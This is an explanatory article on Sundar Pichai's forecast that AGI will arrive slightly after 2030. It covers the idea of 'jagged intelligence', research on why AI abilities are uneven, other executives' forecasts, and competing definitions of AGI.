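A few minutes before he raised p(doom), Fridman asked Pichai when AGI would arrive and whether 2030 was a possibility. Pichai first introduced another term, artificial jagged intelligence (AJI), meaning AI that does some hard tasks very well and fails at some easy ones. He did not know who had used the term first but suggested it might have been Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founding researchers. He thought AI was currently in "the AJI phase".

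In the Lex Fridman Podcast transcript, Pichai's examples of AI failure were numerical errors and miscounting the r's in "strawberry". But he saw "glimpses" of AGI while riding through a crowded San Francisco street in a driverless car from Waymo, an Alphabet company, although the car sometimes seemed impatient. He also saw them in Google's Astra assistant, which answers questions about whatever a phone's camera is pointing at. In a clip played at this point in the interview, a user asks what a skinny building is doing in the neighbourhood, and Astra answers that it is a street light.

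Pichai then said that AGI would "just fall short" of 2030 and come "slightly after that". He found it fascinating that DeepMind, then a new company, had talked in 2010 of needing 20 years. Google's own researchers were thinking of a couple of decades in 2012, when one of their neural networks learned to recognise a cat. Those estimates point to 2030 and about 2032, almost exactly matching Pichai's date. The match may reflect foresight. But people also tend to say "20 years" about something they think is possible but can't yet see how to do, and Pichai may have been influenced by a figure he had heard for years.

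Pichai cared less about the date of AGI than about what would happen before it. He said people "constantly move the line" of what counts as AGI, but whatever they call the technology, by 2030 they will be dealing with its good and bad consequences "in a big way". He felt strongly about this prediction but offered the date only as his "sense". The prediction about consequences has the advantage of not depending on a definition of AGI, but it is vague enough that it would be hard to prove wrong.

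### Where the term came from

Karpathy wrote about "jagged intelligence" on social media on 25 July 2024, and the Irish Times' *How 'jagged intelligence' can reframe the AI debate* (2026) credits him with coining the phrase. According to a copy of the post, *Jagged Intelligence*, the best language models could solve complex mathematical problems, yet one had said that 9.11 was bigger than 9.9, others made senseless moves at tic-tac-toe, and GPT-4o counted two r's in "barrier", which has three. These models struggle to count letters because they read text as tokens rather than individual letters. Pichai may have added "artificial" himself, which gives the abbreviation AJI, which resembles AGI.

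The image of a jagged edge is older than Karpathy's phrase. *Phrase*, a post on the American Dialect Society's mailing list, reports that Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at work, replied to Karpathy with a 2023 paper he co-wrote about a "jagged technological frontier". The post concludes that the paper probably inspired Karpathy, but Mollick's reply shows only that the phrases are similar.

That paper, *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, reports an experiment in which Dell'Acqua, McFowland, Mollick and colleagues randomly assigned 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and some training in how to use it. On a set of 18 tasks within the model's abilities, such as proposing a new shoe for a neglected market, consultants with GPT-4 completed 12% more tasks, worked 25% faster and produced work that graders rated over 40% better. The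 researchers designed another task to be just beyond the model's abilities. Consultants had to advise a company using a spreadsheet and interview notes that changed what the figures meant. About 84% of those without AI got the right answer, and the proportion was 19 percentage points lower among those with AI.

This result is more worrying than Pichai's "strawberry" example. Anyone can count the letters in a word and see that a model is wrong, but the consultants, though skilled, could not tell that AI would mislead them on their task.

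### Why abilities are uneven

*A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) describes AI performance as "pockets" of high competence and "holes" of high error, and shows why high average accuracy may not reassure users. Suppose two assistants each answer 90% of questions correctly. One has a 10% chance of error on every question, while the other is always right on nine topics and always wrong on a tenth. A user who knows the bad topic will prefer the second assistant and avoid asking it about that topic, but a user who doesn't know has to check all its answers, including the 90% that are correct.

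That model describes how unevenness affects users. *Artificial Jagged Intelligence as Uneven Optimization Energy Allocation* (Shu and Wei, 2026) proposes that unevenness comes from training, which changes a model's internal settings in many small steps to improve its score on some objective. The paper treats the total amount of change as limited. If the objective mostly rewards writing code, most of the change goes to abilities that help with code, and other abilities develop late or stay weak. The theory predicts that training at a larger scale on the same narrow objective will not necessarily reduce the unevenness, but that adding objectives for the neglected abilities can revive them. It also predicts that researchers could forecast later unevenness from how concentrated the changes are early in training, which provides a way to test the theory.

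*Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) instead presumes that jagged intelligence comes from a shortage of metacognition, mental flexibility, common sense and a few other general abilities. Metacognition is the ability to monitor and correct one's own thinking. A student who gets a D on a midterm uses it to notice the weakness and work harder. The paper describes an AI agent that apparently lacked this ability while working on a chess endgame, even though it had feedback and tools. The paper also notes that developers may fix the chess example in later models, perhaps even by the time the paper is published.

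The two explanations have different implications for Pichai's date. If weak abilities are just undertrained, a company can pay to train them, and AGI depends partly on money and time. If models lack something general, fixing one failure will leave others of the same kind, and AGI may not arrive until researchers have a new idea. Both explanations could be right, since metacognition may be one of the undertrained abilities.

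Some of the apparent unevenness arises because people are judging different products. Karpathy made this point in 2026, according to The Decoder's *LLMs crush coding and math but choke on casual questions*. Many people formed their opinion from silly mistakes by a free, outdated version of ChatGPT, while others were using the newest models in software that let the models carry out long tasks.

### How the date compared with others

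Pichai was more guarded in an interview with Emily Chang of Bloomberg at a San Francisco conference the week Fridman released the episode. When Chang asked whether AGI might never arrive, Pichai replied, "It's entirely possible," according to The Singju Post's (2025) transcript. He was optimistic about progress, but he said that technologies sometimes hit a "temporary plateau" and that he did not think anyone could say for sure that current methods would lead to AGI. He mentioned Waymo again, this time to show how far AI had to go. He said that a teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours, and that by that standard AI was "quite far from a generalized technology".

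The two interviews are compatible because Chang asked whether AGI would come and Fridman asked when. Someone can think there is a 15% chance that AGI never arrives and still name 2031 or 2032 as the most likely date. However, Pichai's reason does not fully support his answer to Chang, because a temporary plateau would only delay AGI. "Quite far" is also an odd description of something he expected in about six years.

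Pichai's date was close to his colleagues' estimates. At Google's developer conference two weeks earlier, Google co-founder Sergey Brin and Demis Hassabis, who then ran Google DeepMind, were asked whether AGI would arrive before or after 2030. Brin chose just before and Hassabis just after, according to Axios' *Google leaders see AGI arriving around 2030* (2025). Brin also said Google intended Gemini to be "the very first AGI", as VentureBeat's *At Google I/O, Sergey Brin makes surprise appearance* reported. He was enthusiastic about models that reason before they answer, which had existed for less than a year. He thought they were only "at the tip of the iceberg", according to The Singju Post's transcript of the talk.

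Forecasts outside Google varied much more. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wrote in October 2024 that powerful AI could come as early as 2026. *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, described AI automating AI research and becoming superhuman by the end of 2027. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023, whose combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. That standard is far more demanding than Fridman's loose definition of AGI, so part of the gap between 2027 and 2047 comes from forecasting different things.

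### Pichai's estimate a year later

In May 2026 the hosts of Hard Fork noticed that Pichai had left AGI out of his conference speech, although Hassabis had mentioned it in his. Pichai told them there was "inevitable progress towards AGI". He was not certain whether it was three to five or five to ten years away, but the pace of the previous year or two made him feel it was "on the closer side".

| Speaker and date | Estimate | Years implied |
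|---|---|---|
| Brin, May 2025 | Just before 2030 | About 2029 |
| Hassabis, May 2025 | Just after 2030 | About 2031 |
| Pichai, June 2025 | Slightly after 2030 | About 2031 or 2032 |
| Pichai, May 2026, nearer range | 3–5 years | Mid-2029 to mid-2031 |
| Pichai, May 2026, further range | 5–10 years | Mid-2031 to mid-2036 |
| Hassabis, June 2026 | 3–5 years | Mid-2029 to mid-2031 |
| Hassabis, October 2026 | 2–3 years | Late 2028 to late 2029 |

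If Pichai had kept to his 2025 estimate, AGI would have been roughly five or six years away by May 2026, at the start of the further range. He leaned towards the nearer range, so his estimate had probably moved about a year earlier. That change is small, and may be even smaller because the ranges are so wide. His tone changed more, from saying it was "entirely possible" that AGI never arrives to describing "inevitable progress", though inevitable progress towards AGI does not guarantee that it will arrive.

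Pichai also said that, as the head of one of the largest companies in the world, he might choose different language from other people, which is a reason to treat his public estimates with some caution. When the hosts asked about Hassabis's remark that humanity was "in the foothills of the singularity", Pichai explained that Hassabis meant the arrival of AGI by about 2030. He said, "If you believe that, it makes sense," but did not explicitly say that he believed it.

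Hassabis revised his own estimate much further. In May 2026 he still broadly expected AGI around 2030, with 2029 a possibility, according to Axios' *DeepMind CEO* (2026). The Chinese news site The Paper (澎湃新闻) reported in *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026) that in June he said three to five years, with an error of no more than a year. By October, it reported, he was telling the *Wall Street Journal* two to three years, which would put AGI before 2030.

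### What AI could do by late 2026

By then, AI's most impressive abilities had gone far beyond anything Pichai mentioned to Fridman. In November 2026, a proof produced with AI settled the Riemann hypothesis, a question about the distribution of prime numbers that had been open since 1859.

That same month Artificial Analysis, an independent firm that tests AI models, published a much less flattering result for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. On a test of factual knowledge, the model gave a wrong answer to 59% of the questions it did not get right, instead of declining to answer. For example, if it had got 60 out of 100 questions right, it would have answered about 24 of the others wrongly and declined to answer about 16.

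Guessing does much less harm in mathematics than on factual questions. Someone can check a proof line by line, so a hundred failed attempts waste only time if the next one works. A person who asks for an obscure date usually has no such check, and a confident wrong answer looks the same as a right one. AI may therefore be strongest where answers are easy to check, because wrong attempts do little harm there and a reliable check provides a clear signal for training.

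Knowing when one doesn't know is also a form of metacognition, so the 59% fits the diagnosis in *Cognitive Dark Matter*. But Artificial Analysis had measured rates of 11% and 4% for two of Google's Gemini 4 models in October. Such large differences suggest that guessing depends heavily on how a company trains its models and is not a fixed limit of the technology, which is closer to Shu and Wei's account. (A low rate does not show that a model knows more, because a model can achieve one by declining often.)

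Pichai's description of AI as jagged was still accurate 18 months after the interview. His date for AGI depends partly on whether AI has begun to speed up its own development, and Google's leaders gave different impressions of whether it has. In May Pichai told Hard Fork that Google's coding agents could build a simple operating system in 12 hours, which would take a person thousands of hours, but that recursive self-improvement in the usual sense had not arrived. In October Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. AI was writing most of the company's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, and the company's internal index of AI capability had risen at a steady rate. One Gemini 4 model scored above the trend, which the company attributed to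 more computing power and investment in the organisation.

Koray Kavukcuoglu, the lab's chief, gave a different account in an interview published on 29 November. According to The News International, he called recursive self-improvement a major factor in Google's recent gains. Both accounts can be true. Google DeepMind was comparing its progress with its own past trend, and Kavukcuoglu may have been comparing it with what Google would have achieved without AI's help. If each advance is harder than the last, AI could be contributing a great deal while progress only keeps to its old pace. On that reading, AI's help is a reason to expect the trend to continue, but not yet to expect AGI much sooner than the trend implies.

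### Two definitions, two verdicts

Some people in the industry think AGI has already arrived. When GPT-6 Astra was released on 3 September 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally believed the company had reached AGI, according to Fried (2026), in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*. The model could lay out a circuit board, draft a tax return and help improve a result about the gaps between prime numbers. But Brockman left users to decide whether it qualified, and called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, concluded that AGI had become a marketing term. Jensen Huang of Nvidia also said AGI had arrived, but added that there was no chance of thousands of AI agents building a company like his, according to a Chinese round-up by 程 (2026), *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了*.

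Brockman has an obvious interest in saying so, but he has a good case on Fridman's definition. That definition requires expert ability in *many* of the main fields, and AI now matches or exceeds experts in mathematics and in much of software and other desk work. A sceptic could reply that an expert also knows when to say "I don't know", and that many fields involve physical work. Still, the definition doesn't require expert ability in every field, so it allows some failures. By this standard, AGI had probably arrived by the end of 2026, and Pichai's estimate was about four or five years too late.

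Hassabis's definition is much stricter. He requires a system with *all* the cognitive abilities of the human mind, including original thought, and he dismisses high scores on the usual tests as improvements on narrow tasks, according to 程. Kanchwala's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* describes his proposed "Einstein Test" as a way of assessing such intelligence. Developers would give an AI only the scientific knowledge available up to 1901 and see whether it could work out, without hints, what Einstein published in 1905, including special relativity. Proving the Riemann hypothesis is highly original work, but it starts from an exact question that a person had already posed, whereas Einstein had to work out which question to ask.

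Unevenness matters far more under this definition. An AI well above expert level in eight of ten fields of human thought and far below it in the other two would meet Fridman's standard but fail Hassabis's, and further progress in the eight strong fields would not change that. Under Fridman's definition, a jagged AI can count as AGI. Pichai spoke of AJI as a phase before AGI, which fits the stricter definition better. By that definition, AGI had not arrived by December 2026, and "slightly after 2030" could still prove right. Hassabis now expects it a year or two earlier than that, but his date depends on how fast AI improves at whatever it does worst.
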